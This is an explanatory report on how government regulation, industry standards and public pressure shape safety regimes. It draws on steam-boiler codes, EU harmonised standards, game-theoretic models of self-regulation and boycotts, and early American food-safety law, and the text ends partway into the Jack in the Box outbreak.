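# How government regulation, industry standards and public pressure interact in safety regimes

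## The three forces and the ways each acts on the others

A safety regime is the set of rules, practices and pressures that keeps a dangerous product or industry from hurting people. Most regimes combine government regulation, standards that companies write together, and pressure from the public, and each of these affects the other two. A public outcry can lead legislators to pass a law, and they can take its technical content from an industry standard. Legislators may also decide that an industry standard makes a law unnecessary. A government that misjudges these interactions may weaken one safeguard while adding another.

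Steam boilers in the United States are one example. They exploded often in the nineteenth century, with 159 explosions in 1880 alone, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). On March 20, 1905, an old reserve boiler at the R.B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, overheated and exploded, and fire destroyed the wooden building. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, an association of state and city inspectors, puts the toll at 58 dead and 150 injured. According to ASME, a boiler in another Massachusetts shoe factory exploded the next year, and the governor demanded action in his inaugural address. After two years of legislative work, the state had a Board of Boiler Rules with legal authority over how firms built, repaired and maintained boilers. Ohio followed in 1911.

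*A Century as a Jurisdiction*, by Cook, a California state engineer, describes how state laws kept manufacturers from selling boilers in any state whose requirements they did not meet, and how difficult and expensive it was to comply with several codes at once. In 1911 the president of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), who also ran a boiler company, proposed a single national code. A former member of the Massachusetts board chaired the ASME committee that wrote it. The society issued the code in 1914 and published it in 1915, in 114 small pages. Some manufacturers fought it, and one Philadelphia engineer accused the society of promoting state control of boiler design and of trying to sabotage his firm.

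The code had no legal force by itself. California made it part of the state's safety orders from January 1917, and by 1921 at least six other states were applying it to new boilers, though Massachusetts still used its own rules. The state inspectors founded the National Board in 1919, and in 1921 its founder called it "the enforcement body of the ASME Boiler Code Committee". It was odd for public officials to describe themselves as the enforcers of a private committee's text, but the arrangement lasted. By ASME's count early this century, 49 of the 50 states had adopted parts of the code by law.

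### What each force supplies and lacks

Regulation, in the sense used here, means binding rules that a public body makes under statute and enforces with penalties. An industry standard is a technical or management requirement that companies, a trade association or a standards body write, and it stays voluntary unless a law or a contract adopts it. Public pressure is anything citizens, customers, victims, campaigners, employees or journalists do that makes unsafe conduct costly for a firm, or inaction costly for a government. (Usage varies. The political scientist Steurer (2013), in *Disentangling governance*, applies the word "regulation" to all three, and arrives at seven types once he has added the partnerships between government, business and civil society.)

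Regulation supplies sanctions but tends to lack speed and technical knowledge. South Carolina, the last state without a boiler law, took 30 years and 20 bills to pass one. The National Board says legislators had to learn about equipment that was wholly unfamiliar to them and that most did not care about.

Industry standards supply the technical detail. By 2001 the boiler code had grown to more than 16,000 pages and was maintained by over 800 volunteers, work that no legislature could do. But a standards committee cannot fine anyone, and a firm that ignores a purely voluntary standard may lose nothing.

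Public pressure draws the attention that makes legislators and company directors act now rather than later, but it is unreliable. The boilers of the steamship Sultana exploded on the Mississippi in 1865 and more than 1,500 people died, roughly 26 times the toll at Brockton. According to ASME's history, the country was busy with reconstruction after the Civil War and cared little for a full investigation. An angry public also cannot say precisely what it wants, and engineers supply the specific numbers. For example, California's 1917 orders required boilers with a certain type of riveted seam to have a safety factor (the ratio of the pressure that would burst the boiler to the pressure at which it may run) of 4.5 when new, 4.75 after ten years and 5.5 after twenty.

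### Six links

With three forces there are six directions of influence.

Regulation influences industry standards mostly through the threat of legislation. For example, four European associations of PVC makers set up a voluntary agreement, Vinyl 2010, after legislators threatened to act on PVC's environmental problems. Political scientists call this self-regulation "in the shadow of hierarchy", and Steurer adds that self-regulation often needs a firm legal setting to work at all.

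Industry standards also affect regulation. They can supply the text of a regulation, as the boiler code did in California, or make regulation look unnecessary. Steurer holds that apparent business initiatives are normally strategic moves to ease or pre-empt rules from outside.

Public pressure acts on regulation by making some hazards harder for legislators to ignore. While South Carolina's bill was before the legislature in 2005, a boiler explosion killed an operator, Tommy Jarvis. His family attended hearings, wrote to legislators and telephoned the governor, who had reportedly leaned towards a veto. He let the bill become law unsigned. The family's campaign was only part of the reason. The Senate had passed the bill before the accident, and the deadlock had ended earlier, when the sponsors left out pressure vessels (sealed tanks that hold gas or liquid under pressure) and commercial users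 dropped their opposition. Public pressure sped up a compromise that the parties had already reached, which covered less equipment than the inspectors wanted.

Regulation can also create public pressure, chiefly by making firms disclose information. The US Toxics Release Inventory requires plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals and leaves neighbours, customers and investors to draw conclusions. Steurer classes such laws as hybrids because they influence firms only in combination with outside pressure or with voluntary action by firms that want to avoid that pressure. Conversely, because South Carolina had no boiler law, nobody there had to report accidents, so campaigners for a law had no accident statistics to support their case.

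Public pressure affects industry standards directly when campaigners go to firms instead of governments. The Carnegie Endowment's *Public and Private Interests in Global Regulation* describes how a small group of environmentalists and sympathetic executives wrote the CERES Principles on corporate environmental conduct after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. According to the same chapter, activists often turn to companies because governments have refused them.

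Industry standards can also weaken or strengthen public pressure. In 1994 the American Forest and Paper Association launched its own certification scheme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, in response to the more demanding Forest Stewardship Council, which environmental groups had helped to create. Shoppers who see a label on timber may not check which scheme it belongs to, so a less demanding scheme can reduce the pressure on firms. But a published standard can increase pressure too, because it gives campaigners specific requirements to hold a firm to.

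### How a private standard acquires legal force

The simplest method is incorporation by reference, in which a law or rule cites an existing standard and makes it binding on firms as if the legislature or agency had written it. California's 1917 order did this in one sentence, which declared the 1914 code "made a part of these orders". The practice is now routine. The *Standards Incorporated by Reference (SIBR) Database* from NIST, the US standards institute, listed 20,562 citations of 8,719 separate standards in federal regulations in November 2026. Many of these standards come from industry. The federal rule on toddler beds, for instance, cites one from ASTM International, a private body. Others do not, such as the Postal Service's mailing manuals, which the Postal Service itself cites.

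American policy has favoured this method since the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) requires federal agencies to use "voluntary consensus standards" rather than write their own, unless using them would be unlawful or impractical. A standard qualifies only if the body that writes it is open to interested parties, keeps any single interest from dominating, follows due process, hears appeals and reaches general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity. An agency that writes its own standard instead must report its reasons.

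How much this constrains a regulator is debatable. The circular defines a standard as "impractical" if it would be inadequate or ineffectual for the agency's purposes, so an agency with its own engineers can always argue that it need not use one. An agency without them will find it hard to show that an industry committee's standard is inadequate, and the reporting duty applies only to agencies that depart from such standards.

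The European Union instead states aims in its product laws and leaves the tests to recognised "harmonised" standards. Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, a Romanian news report of October 2026, gives the example that the law can require a toy to be safe without listing every test the maker must run. A maker that follows the harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities treat the product as complying with the law unless someone shows otherwise. The standard is voluntary, but a maker that uses another method must prove that it meets the legal requirement. About 3,650 of some 27,000 European standards are harmonised, and the EU's AI Act uses the same approach.

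South Carolina's boiler law works partly in the European way. It requires new installations to meet "generally accepted nationwide engineering standards" and accepts conformity with the most recent edition of the ASME code as proof. Because it refers to the most recent edition, the law stays current as the code changes, whereas the fixed text California adopted in 1917 could go out of date. But South Carolina's approach also lets a private committee change what satisfies the law without a vote in the legislature.

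Both devices share two weaknesses of the standards they rely on: delay and limited access. A European standard takes six years to write on average, so a law can take effect before the technical guidance exists. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that in October 2026 the European Commission proposed changes meant to cut the average to four years, with clearer rules for fallback "common specifications" when no standard is ready. Access is limited because standards bodies often sell their documents, so a citizen may have to pay to read what the law requires. Campaigners and journalists can hardly press a firm to obey a rule they have not been able to read. California printed the whole boiler code in its first safety orders, but from 1925 it referred readers to a special edition at $1.30 plus postage. European courts have since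 ruled that standards cited in EU law are part of that law and must be free. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act requires that a standard incorporated into a regulation be "reasonably available" to the people the regulation affects, which need not mean free of charge.

### Reinforcing and displacing

One force reinforces another when it increases the other's effect on safety, and displaces it when it reduces that effect. Suppose a rule alone would prevent 40 accidents a year and a standard alone would prevent 30. If together they prevent 90, the standard has reinforced the rule, because adding the rule to the standard prevents 60 more accidents instead of 40. If together they prevent 50, the standard has displaced half of the rule's effect, because adding the rule prevents only 20 more.

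In the second case, 50 is still better than 40. Displacement makes people less safe only when the loss exceeds the gain. The clearest way this happens is forestalling, where voluntary action by firms prevents or delays stricter regulation, whether or not the firms intended it. If the legislature drops the rule because of the standard, 30 accidents are prevented instead of 40. But if the legislature was never going to pass the rule, all 30 are a gain. Most disputes about self-regulation depend on what the government would otherwise have done, which is seldom observable.

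### Five features to watch

Some features of an industry plausibly decide which way the links run. The five below are hypotheses to test against cases.

The public and regulators can more easily hold a firm responsible when people can see the harm and trace it to that firm. When a boiler explodes, it is clear which factory it happened in. When the harm comes from a slow poison, or from a fault in a component that many suppliers share, it is not obvious which firm the public should blame or the regulator should take to court.

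Frequent accidents give an industry evidence for its standards and sustain public attention. Cook reports 300 to 400 violent boiler explosions a year in the early 1900s, with 400 to 500 deaths, and these provided a great deal of evidence about seams, plates and valves. An industry whose typical accident happens once in thirty years must write its standards largely from theory, and public attention will lapse long before the next accident.

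When firms share a reputation, one company's accident damages them all, so even a careful firm has a selfish reason to police a careless one. The Carnegie Endowment chapter gives the example of drug companies, which keep strict marketing standards because bad practice by some would undermine trust in the whole market. When firms do not share a reputation, a safe firm may gain from a rival's disaster.

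Outsiders could check whether boilers complied. In 1920 inspectors from one insurer, Hartford Steam Boiler, carried out 393,900 internal inspections and found 212,739 defects, 23,063 of which they called dangerous. The insurer had reason to inspect carefully because it would have to pay for an explosion. California accepted insurers' inspections in place of its own.

A regulator also needs credible sanctions and expertise of its own. In the theory of the enforcement pyramid, a regulator begins with persuasion and escalates to penalties, which works only if firms find the penalties credible. South Carolina's act allows a civil penalty of at most $5,000 per violation, which may deter a laundry but will hardly deter a large manufacturer. A regulator without the expertise to judge a standard has to rely on the industry's assessment of it.

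### What comparisons between industries can show

Evidence about these features comes largely from the histories of particular industries, which have well-known limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for artificial intelligence from nuclear technology. Several of these works acknowledge that history offers no direct counterfactuals, that a single case is a sample of one, and that the surviving record may be biased. Adding industries helps less than one might hope, because boilers, food, aircraft, reactors, chemicals and cars make only six cases, and five features might each explain the outcome.

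The selection of cases is another problem. Famous successes have more histories written about them than voluntary standards that achieved nothing, and the organisations responsible for the successes often write those histories. ASME may well be right to call the safety record of equipment built to its code "outstanding", but as the code's publisher it has an interest in saying so.

The three forces also move together. The Brockton explosion set off a public outcry, the outcry led to the Massachusetts law, and conflict between state laws led to the national code, while insurers inspected boilers throughout. If explosions then became rarer, the sequence alone cannot show how much each force contributed. South Carolina had no boiler law for ninety years after the code, but it cannot serve as a control group because, without a law, nobody there had to count accidents. Even with good counts, the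 comparison would be doubtful, since manufacturers who built to the code for every other state presumably sold the same boilers there.

Hatz nevertheless defends such comparisons, arguing that much of their value does not depend on close similarity. They supply concepts, widen the range of policies that people are willing to discuss, and reveal possible failures. In Hatz's view, it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why. This defense seems right when the aim is to identify mechanisms. A history can establish that a private code became law through a particular series of steps, or that campaigners lacked evidence because there was no reporting duty. But to estimate how often a mechanism operates, or how many injuries it prevents, researchers need comparisons in which one force changed while the others did not.

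## What theories predict when firms, regulators and campaigners respond to one another

Several theorists have tried to predict what firms, regulators and campaigners will do when each expects the others to respond. They agree that a firm's voluntary efforts depend on what it expects to happen if it makes none, but disagree about whether governments should make campaigning easier and who gains when a firm regulates itself.

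### Persuasion first, with penalties behind it

In the 1980s most regulators believed in persuading firms, while most scholars of regulation believed in punishing them. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued for persuasion first and punishment if that failed. They drew on the political scientist John Scholz, who had described inspection as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. The firm can comply or evade, and the regulator can cooperate or prosecute. In a single encounter the firm evades and the regulator prosecutes, but if they expect to keep meeting, the regulator does well to play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating until the firm cheats, punishing the cheating, and forgiving the firm once it complies again.

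Braithwaite's fieldwork in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes gave a second reason for the same policy. Some nursing homes made costly changes at an inspector's request in places where authorities never prosecuted anyone, and their managers explained that it was the law or best for the residents. Opening with threats insults such people. Persuasion is also cheaper than going to court, and staff tell a friendly inspector more about hazards than they tell a hostile one. But a regulator that only persuades invites other firms to exploit it, and Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that anyone can reliably tell the two kinds of firm apart in advance.

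The resulting policy is the enforcement pyramid. In Ayres and Braithwaite's example, most cases end at the base, with persuasion. A firm that does not respond gets a warning letter, then a civil fine, then a criminal prosecution, then a temporary shutdown, and finally loses its licence. The middle steps matter as much as the top. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air can almost never use it, because the public would find the penalty excessive for most offences, and the station knows this. Escalating penalties also make stalling unprofitable. Without them, a firm that expects to negotiate may hold out even when compliance is cheap, because delay saves money and may win concessions.

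A second pyramid applies to the whole industry. The government first lets firms regulate themselves. If that fails, it requires each firm to write its own rules, which the state approves and enforces. If that also fails, the government imposes detailed rules. The threat of stricter rules gives a trade association a reason to discipline free riders, whose conduct could bring those rules on everyone.

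Ayres and Braithwaite predict that the more severe a regulator's maximum penalty is, the less often the regulator will need to use it. Their evidence for this was thin. An earlier study by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky grouped 96 Australian regulators by their enforcement habits and found a cluster of "benign big guns", such as the central bank and the broadcasting tribunal, which had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The data could not show whether these agencies achieved their aims better than the rest. An agency that never uses its powers may be highly persuasive, or the industry may have captured it. Later evidence may be stronger. The *responsive regulation* page on Braithwaite's own website lists a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence among the evidence that the approach is effective.

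### Campaigners as a third party

Capture is hard to guard against because the conditions that let a regulator and a firm trust each other also let the firm win the regulator over. In the Australian study, agencies prosecuted less when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept visiting the same firms, and when many inspectors had once worked in the industry. Scholz's theory of cooperation and a theory of capture both predict this pattern. The usual precautions are to rotate inspectors and limit their discretion, but these also prevent the familiarity that cooperation depends on.

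Ayres and Braithwaite's solution is "tripartism", which makes a public-interest group a full third party to regulation. The group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. If the regulator lets a firm off, the group can expose the decision or bring the case itself. Their simplest example is workplace safety, where elected union representatives accompany the inspector, attend the closing meeting, receive the report, and can pursue enforcement if the inspector does not. When they wrote, most Australian states had recently reformed their safety laws along these lines.

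Ayres and Braithwaite's *Tripartism* (1991), an earlier version of the argument, traces the right to sue to private prosecutions in fourteenth- and fifteenth-century England. The US Congress had recently revived the device in the False Claims Act, and a wave of private cases followed, mostly against defence contractors.

Companies can capture campaign groups too. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that rivals must be able to challenge any group that holds a seat, and that even an absent group can have influence if it might turn up. In the early 1980s the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations had the resources to sit on only about 50 of the committees that wrote the country's product standards. It asked some of the others only for their drafts and minutes, and the standards body knew that leaving the federation uninformed could cause political trouble later.

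*Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of Ayres and Braithwaite's book, argues that they underrate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. Ayres and Braithwaite would accept a third party with interests of its own, such as a trade union or, in a case about the quality of cars, an association of car-rental firms. They also call their case purely theoretical and concede that tripartism will fail where the weaker party has no information and no base of power. That concession matters for hazards whose harm is spread thinly across millions of people, who have nothing like a union to represent them.

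In *Smart Regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2017) extend the pyramid to three faces: government action, industry self-regulation, and action by third parties, commercial or not. Pressure can escalate up any of them. Gunningham and Sinclair trace the idea to a 1998 book of the same name, which they wrote with Grabosky. The boiler insurers of the early twentieth century fit the third face. An insurer that refuses to cover a dangerous boiler can impose a cost on its owner even where the state inspector can threaten only a small fine.

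### Doing just enough to prevent a law

In the pyramid, the government can escalate whenever it chooses. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) model a harder case, in which stricter rules come only if citizens go to the trouble of demanding them. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens see this and then decide whether to organise. If they do, both sides lobby, and the outcome determines how much more pollution the law requires firms to cut. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods.

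Because campaigning is expensive, firms can prevent a campaign for a law by voluntarily offering less than the law would deliver. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to citizens and winning it would cost them 30. A voluntary clean-up worth slightly more than 70 would then leave them nothing to gain from a campaign. (This simplifies the model, in which the clean-up also changes what a campaign could achieve.) If a campaign would cost 100 or more, the firms need do nothing. If it would cost very little, they would have to offer nearly as much as the law, and may prefer to offer nothing and fight. Making it easier to organise therefore increases voluntary action at first, but past some point firms may stop offering it.

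Each firm would also like the others to pay for the clean-up that would prevent a new law. Some firms still act voluntarily, because a firm will contribute if the whole effort would fail without it. But in some cases firms would prevent a law if they acted together and fail to do so when they act separately. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should let firms coordinate on pollution cuts.

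Their best-known result is that when firms head off a law by acting voluntarily, both they and citizens are better off than if firms had done nothing and citizens had campaigned for the law. Firms must gain, or they would not have acted. A voluntary cut makes citizens less eager for further cuts and makes firms resist them more strongly, so a campaign would add less protection through the law. But that reduction would be smaller than the voluntary cut itself, so citizens who campaigned would still get more protection, and spend less to get it, than if firms had done nothing. Since citizens could have had this better outcome and chose not to campaign, they must be at least as well off without campaigning. The proof requires that one side's lobbying has little effect on how much an extra dollar of the other side's lobbying achieves. The result may also fail if voluntary action weakens public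 demand for law more than the model allows, a possibility that survey experiments have since tested.

In this model, a voluntary scheme can leave the public better off even if it prevents fewer accidents than the law would have, because the public saves the cost of campaigning for the law. The model treats all citizens as identical, so it cannot represent cases where some people save that cost and others suffer the extra accidents. It also compares the scheme with the law that lobbying would have produced, which Maxwell and colleagues show to be weaker than the ideal one because a large public organises less effectively than a few firms.

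Maxwell and colleagues conclude that governments should be wary of paying for consumer advocates, because if campaigning becomes too easy, firms may abandon voluntary action and everyone may lose. This conflicts with tripartism less than it seems to, because Ayres and Braithwaite want campaigners to help enforce existing laws, while Maxwell and colleagues are concerned with campaigns for new ones. Maxwell and colleagues also agree that a subsidy can prompt firms to act where citizens have no hope of organising.

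They tested their main prediction, that a greater threat of regulation brings more voluntary action, on data from the Toxics Release Inventory. They chose 17 chemicals that they describe as unregulated at the time. Releases of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. They measured the threat by the number of people in each state who belonged to two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. One more member per thousand residents was associated with a drop in the release rate (pounds released per dollar of industrial shipments) of about 5% of the average. The general decline over time was larger, about 9% of the average each year.

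Pollution may itself affect who joins environmental groups, or who moves to which state. Maxwell and colleagues therefore estimated each state's membership from other facts, including its level of education and its Republican vote, and used the estimate in place of the actual figure. This works only if education and voting affect pollution solely through membership, which is doubtful because they may also affect how strictly a state enforces its other environmental laws. The test also cannot separate the effect of a threatened law from that of direct embarrassment. Maxwell and colleagues cite a finding that the firms whose share prices fell most when the first emissions figures came out later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Investors could have brought about those cuts even with no law in prospect. The test therefore supports the prediction but does not show that fear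 of regulation was the cause.

### Why firms and regulators keep each other waiting

Firms move once in that model and citizens reply, so timing plays little part. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2015) let a firm and a regulator act at any moment, or never. Once the firm regulates itself, the regulator gains s a year. Direct regulation brings the same protection but costs the regulator an extra q a year in monitoring, so it gains only s − q. Self-regulation costs the firm c a year, and public rules cost it c + k, where k is the burden of paperwork and clumsy requirements. Both sides discount the future at rate r. No regulation is the firm's first choice and the regulator's last, but both prefer self-regulation to public rules.

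In the only stable outcome, each side might act at any time and neither can predict when the other will. If the regulator were sure to step in immediately, the firm would regulate itself first and save k. But if the firm were sure to do that, the regulator would wait and save q, and a firm that expects the regulator to wait has no reason to act.

Each side must act at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between acting now and waiting. Acting now is worth s − q a year to the regulator. If the firm self-regulates at a rate of φ a year, waiting is worth φs/(r + φ), which equals s − q when φ = r(s − q)/q. Self-regulating now costs the firm c a year. If the regulator acts at a rate of γ a year, waiting costs the firm γ(c + k)/(γ + r), which equals c when γ = rc/k. The expected delay before either acts is 1/(φ + γ) years, and the chance that the regulator acts first is γ/(φ + γ).

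If r = 0.1, s = 3, q = 1, c = 1 and k = 0.5, both rates are 0.2 a year, so each side has slightly less than a one-in-five chance of acting in a given year if the other has not. The table shows what happens when one cost changes.

| Case | Firm's rate | Regulator's rate | Expected delay | Chance of public rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 years | 50% |
| Direct regulation is cheaper for the regulator (q = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.4 years | 29% |
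| Public rules are more burdensome for the firm (k = 1) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.3 years | 33% |

A regulator that can regulate cheaply thus regulates less often, because the firm acts sooner when it doesn't expect the regulator to hold back. This agrees with Ayres and Braithwaite's claim about big sticks, though for a different reason. More surprisingly, the third row shows that harsher public rules lengthen the delay, because a smaller chance of regulation is enough to keep the firm willing to act.

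These results deserve some caution because in the model each side acts at a rate that keeps the other indifferent, so that rate depends only on the other side's costs. Egorov and Harstad acknowledge that equilibria of this kind often have counter-intuitive properties, and no actual agency sets its chance of acting to keep a company indifferent. The delay is easier to believe, because the firm can take advantage of the regulator's wish to avoid the work of regulating as long as both sides prefer self-regulation and neither can commit in advance.

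The same payoffs imply that a credible deadline would benefit the regulator. If a statute automatically brought public rules into force on a near date unless the firm had self-regulated, the firm would do so just before that date. With the starting values, the present value of the regulator's benefits would rise from 20 towards 30. The firm would lose almost nothing, because its expected cost in the waiting game already equals the cost of self-regulating on the first day.

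### Who gains when a firm can regulate itself

Whether the option of self-regulation helps campaigners depends on whether a regulator backs them. Without a regulator, a boycott would be pointless if the firm had no way of regulating itself, because it could not give the campaigners what they wanted. Once the firm can self-regulate, campaigners have a reason to put pressure on it, since they may win something, possibly at the firm's expense.

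If there is an active regulator and the firm cannot regulate itself, the regulator imposes rules at once. Activists get their full benefit from the first day, and the firm bears the full cost of public rules, which is 15 in present value with the numbers above. When self-regulation is possible, the regulator waits in the hope that the firm will act. The firm's expected cost falls to 10, and the delay reduces the value of the activists' benefit by a fifth. The regulator ends up with 20 in either case, because its loss from the delay equals what it hoped to save.

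In this more precise account of forestalling, the mere possibility that a firm will do the right thing is enough to delay the law, so the firm need not deceive anyone or run a weak programme. In the published version of the paper, Egorov and Harstad (2017) add that the theory is consistent with more activism and self-regulation in the United States and more public regulation in Europe, though many other differences between the two could explain that.

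### What a boycott changes

In 1995 Greenpeace organised a boycott of Shell over its plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage facility, in the Atlantic. Sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by as much as 40%, and the company gave in after two months, although governments had supported its plan. Years of boycotts of Nestlé over its marketing of infant formula produced no credible voluntary action. Governments eventually intervened, and in 2003 India effectively banned the company's promotion of breast-milk substitutes and feeding bottles.

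Egorov and Harstad treat a boycott as a war of attrition, in which both sides lose money and each hopes the other will give up first. During the boycott, the regulator acts at the rate r[(c/k + s/q)(e/b) + c/k], where b is the activists' yearly benefit from regulation and e is their yearly cost of continuing the boycott. If that cost is a fifth of the benefit (e/b = 0.2), the starting values give a rate of 0.3, compared with 0.2 when no boycott is possible. The firm's own rate stays at 0.2, so when a regulator is present, a boycott speeds up public regulation but doesn't make the firm more likely to reform itself.

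Yet the regulator in this model does not care about the boycott. It acts at a higher rate because activists would otherwise have no reason to continue. The result explains why activists might persist, but not why an official would respond to them. In another equilibrium, the regulator stays idle during a boycott and the firm's rate rises to 0.5. The combined rate is 0.5 in both equilibria, up from 0.4 without a boycott. It is therefore safer to predict this increase than to predict whether it will come from law or voluntary action.

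The presence of a regulator also affects how long activists hold out. Suppose a boycott costs the firm 2 a year, and the firm recovers goodwill worth 1 a year if activists call it off. With no regulator, the boycott lasts 14 years on average and succeeds 29% of the time. With one, it lasts 16 months and brings about some kind of regulation 67% of the time, even though activists are five times as quick to give up. They give up sooner because the law may well come anyway. Egorov and Harstad therefore call activism and public regulation substitutes, because boycotts are rarer and shorter where regulators are more active.

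Predictions about which boycotts succeed are shakier. In the 2015 version, when no regulator is present, a boycott is more likely to fail if it hurts the firm badly and the activists little, another odd consequence of keeping everyone indifferent. Three years later, Egorov and Harstad's article for the London School of Economics, *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive*, summarised the published theory as predicting the opposite, which is more natural. Customers in a competitive industry can easily switch, so a boycott hurts activists little, hurts the firm badly and is likely to work. Egorov and Harstad point out that Shell sold much the same petrol as its rivals, while Nestlé dominated its markets. Two well-known cases are weak support, and since the prediction reverses between versions, it depends heavily on how one models the boycott.

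More enforcers do not always put more pressure on a firm. In an appendix to the 2015 paper, Egorov and Harstad consider a firm that faces both a regulator and activists powerful enough to make it give in as soon as they start a boycott. Each enforcer would rather the other acted, so both hold back, and the firm regulates itself less readily than if it faced only one of them. The three-sided pyramid could have the same problem if government, industry bodies and campaigners all assume that somebody else will escalate.

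### When the assumptions fail

Egorov and Harstad assume that a firm cannot reverse self-regulation. A company that redesigns its factory comes close to meeting that assumption, but one that issues a code of conduct can drop it when public attention moves on. Maxwell and colleagues make the same assumption and say that a voluntary step has no strategic effect unless it binds the firm. They suggest that a firm can bind itself, for example, by building the change into its production process or by advertising it so heavily that a retreat would damage the brand. A regulator that understood the difference between binding steps and revocable promises would ignore the promises and act at once, but in practice a government may not notice the difference until the promise lapses.

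The model also assumes that self-regulation protects people as well as the law would. At the starting values, self-regulation is worth 3 a year to the regulator and public rules are worth 2. If a voluntary programme delivers less than two-thirds of what the regulator expected, it is therefore worse than regulating directly, and the regulator was wrong to wait for it. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme raised this worry early on. According to Maxwell and colleagues, Union Carbide used the programme as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices. Laws can also fall short. After San Francisco banned restaurants in 2010 from giving away a toy with meals that failed certain nutritional limits, McDonald's began charging ten cents for the toy.

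Finally, everyone in the model knows everyone's costs. In practice, a firm knows far better than its regulator what a safety measure would cost, and it gains by exaggerating that cost if this makes public rules look too expensive to impose. Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal to give campaigners the regulator's information helps only if the regulator has this cost information.

Egorov and Harstad (2019) drop this assumption in an unfinished paper, *Informing Markets vs. Regulators*. In their model, neither buyers nor the regulator knows which products are harmful, and activists who find out must choose whom to tell. They tell buyers when the industry is very competitive, and the regulator when most products are probably harmful, because boycotters would then have few better products to switch to. Firms in very competitive markets fear boycotts more than lobbying, so a regulator that wants them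 to improve voluntarily may do best to refuse to hear activists, who would then be more likely to go to buyers. In a concentrated industry, the regulator should listen to activists.

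## Food: outbreaks, buyers' standards and the law

Many American food companies in the late nineteenth century wanted government regulation, either to hamper rivals or to reassure customers. Dairy farmers won a federal tax on margarine in 1886, and the big Chicago meatpackers came to see a government inspector's stamp as a selling point. In Egorov and Harstad's model, by contrast, government regulation is one of the worst outcomes for a firm.

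### The laws of 1906

On June 30, 1906, President Theodore Roosevelt signed two food laws. The Pure Food and Drugs Act banned interstate trade in adulterated or mislabelled food and medicine. The Meat Inspection Act, as the economist Marc Law summarises it, required inspection of animals before and after slaughter and set sanitary standards for meat plants. The traditional account credits *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about the Chicago slaughterhouses, published as a book that February.

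Law and Libecap (2006), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, give a more complicated account of the food and drugs law. Companies that sold across the country wanted one national law because they needed a lawyer in each state to know the local rules. But each industry also wanted wording that would hurt its competitors, and for years they blocked one another. Hog farmers backed a bill in 1892 because rivals were adding cottonseed oil to lard, but cottonseed producers stopped the bill in the House. By 1900 any wording would offend one of two camps of baking powder makers. Blended-whiskey firms fought a clause requiring them to disclose their ingredients, and newspapers that depended on patent-medicine advertisements opposed drug regulation.

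Journalism broke the deadlock. In the autumn of 1905 Samuel Hopkins Adams described in *Collier's* how much alcohol and opium such medicines contained, and women's groups sent Congress large numbers of petitions. Harvey Wiley, whose Bureau of Chemistry would enforce the law, supplied campaigners with chemical analyses. Only 32% of senators had voted to consider a very similar bill in 1903, but 71% voted for the bill that became law in February 1906. The two votes were on different questions, so the increase is only a rough measure of the press's influence. Adams probably did more than Sinclair to win senators' votes, since *The Jungle* reached bookshops in the month of the second vote.

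The novel mattered more for meat, where the packers already had a use for federal inspection. Around 1880 Germany and other European countries banned American pork over fears of disease, and meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882. *Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024) describes how the packers at first feared inspection would look like an admission of guilt, then realised it would help them sell. An 1891 law provided inspection at public expense, compulsory for exports and optional for meat sold between states.

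After *The Jungle* was published, a Senate bill would have made meatpackers pay for a much stricter inspection system. Their representative told a House committee that they had "no objection" to any number of inspectors as long as somebody else paid, and he asked Congress to bring smaller competitors under the same rules. The final act met both demands. Public anger largely determined when Congress acted, but the packers had a large say in who paid.

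Newman, an economist hostile to regulation, calls this cronyism, but a law that helps large firms may also protect customers. Government investigators visited 21 Chicago plants that spring. Wade (1991), in *The Problem with Classroom Use of Upton Sinclair's The Jungle*, reports that they found mixed conditions in the 18 plants with federal inspection and generally unsanitary conditions in the three without it. Three plants are a small sample, but they suggest that the packers' uninspected competitors needed inspecting.

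The same investigators said Sinclair's story that poisoned rats went into the meat was a deliberate misrepresentation. Roosevelt held back their findings and used a harsher report by two other officials, who had found dirty rooms and equipment. According to Klein, writing for History.com, the packers gave in after Roosevelt threatened to publish that report in full, at a time when meat sales were falling and Germany and France had banned American meat. False claims contributed to the public pressure that won a useful law in 1906.

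### The Jack in the Box outbreak

In 1993, federal inspectors still judged carcasses largely by sight and smell, which cannot detect bacteria. Food Safety News' *Policy Changes in the Wake of the Jack in the Box* reports that this "poke and sniff" method was the accepted procedure at the time.

The industry had already had a warning in 1982, when hamburgers from McDonald's infected at least 47 people in Oregon and Michigan with E. coli O157:H7. This bacterium lives in healthy cattle and can cause kidney failure in children. Health agencies never named the chain. According to Food Safety News' *Jack in the Box and the Decline of E. coli*, many in the industry dismissed the outbreaks of the next decade as one-offs, and the chief executive of the Jack in the Box restaurant chain had not heard of the bacterium before 1993.

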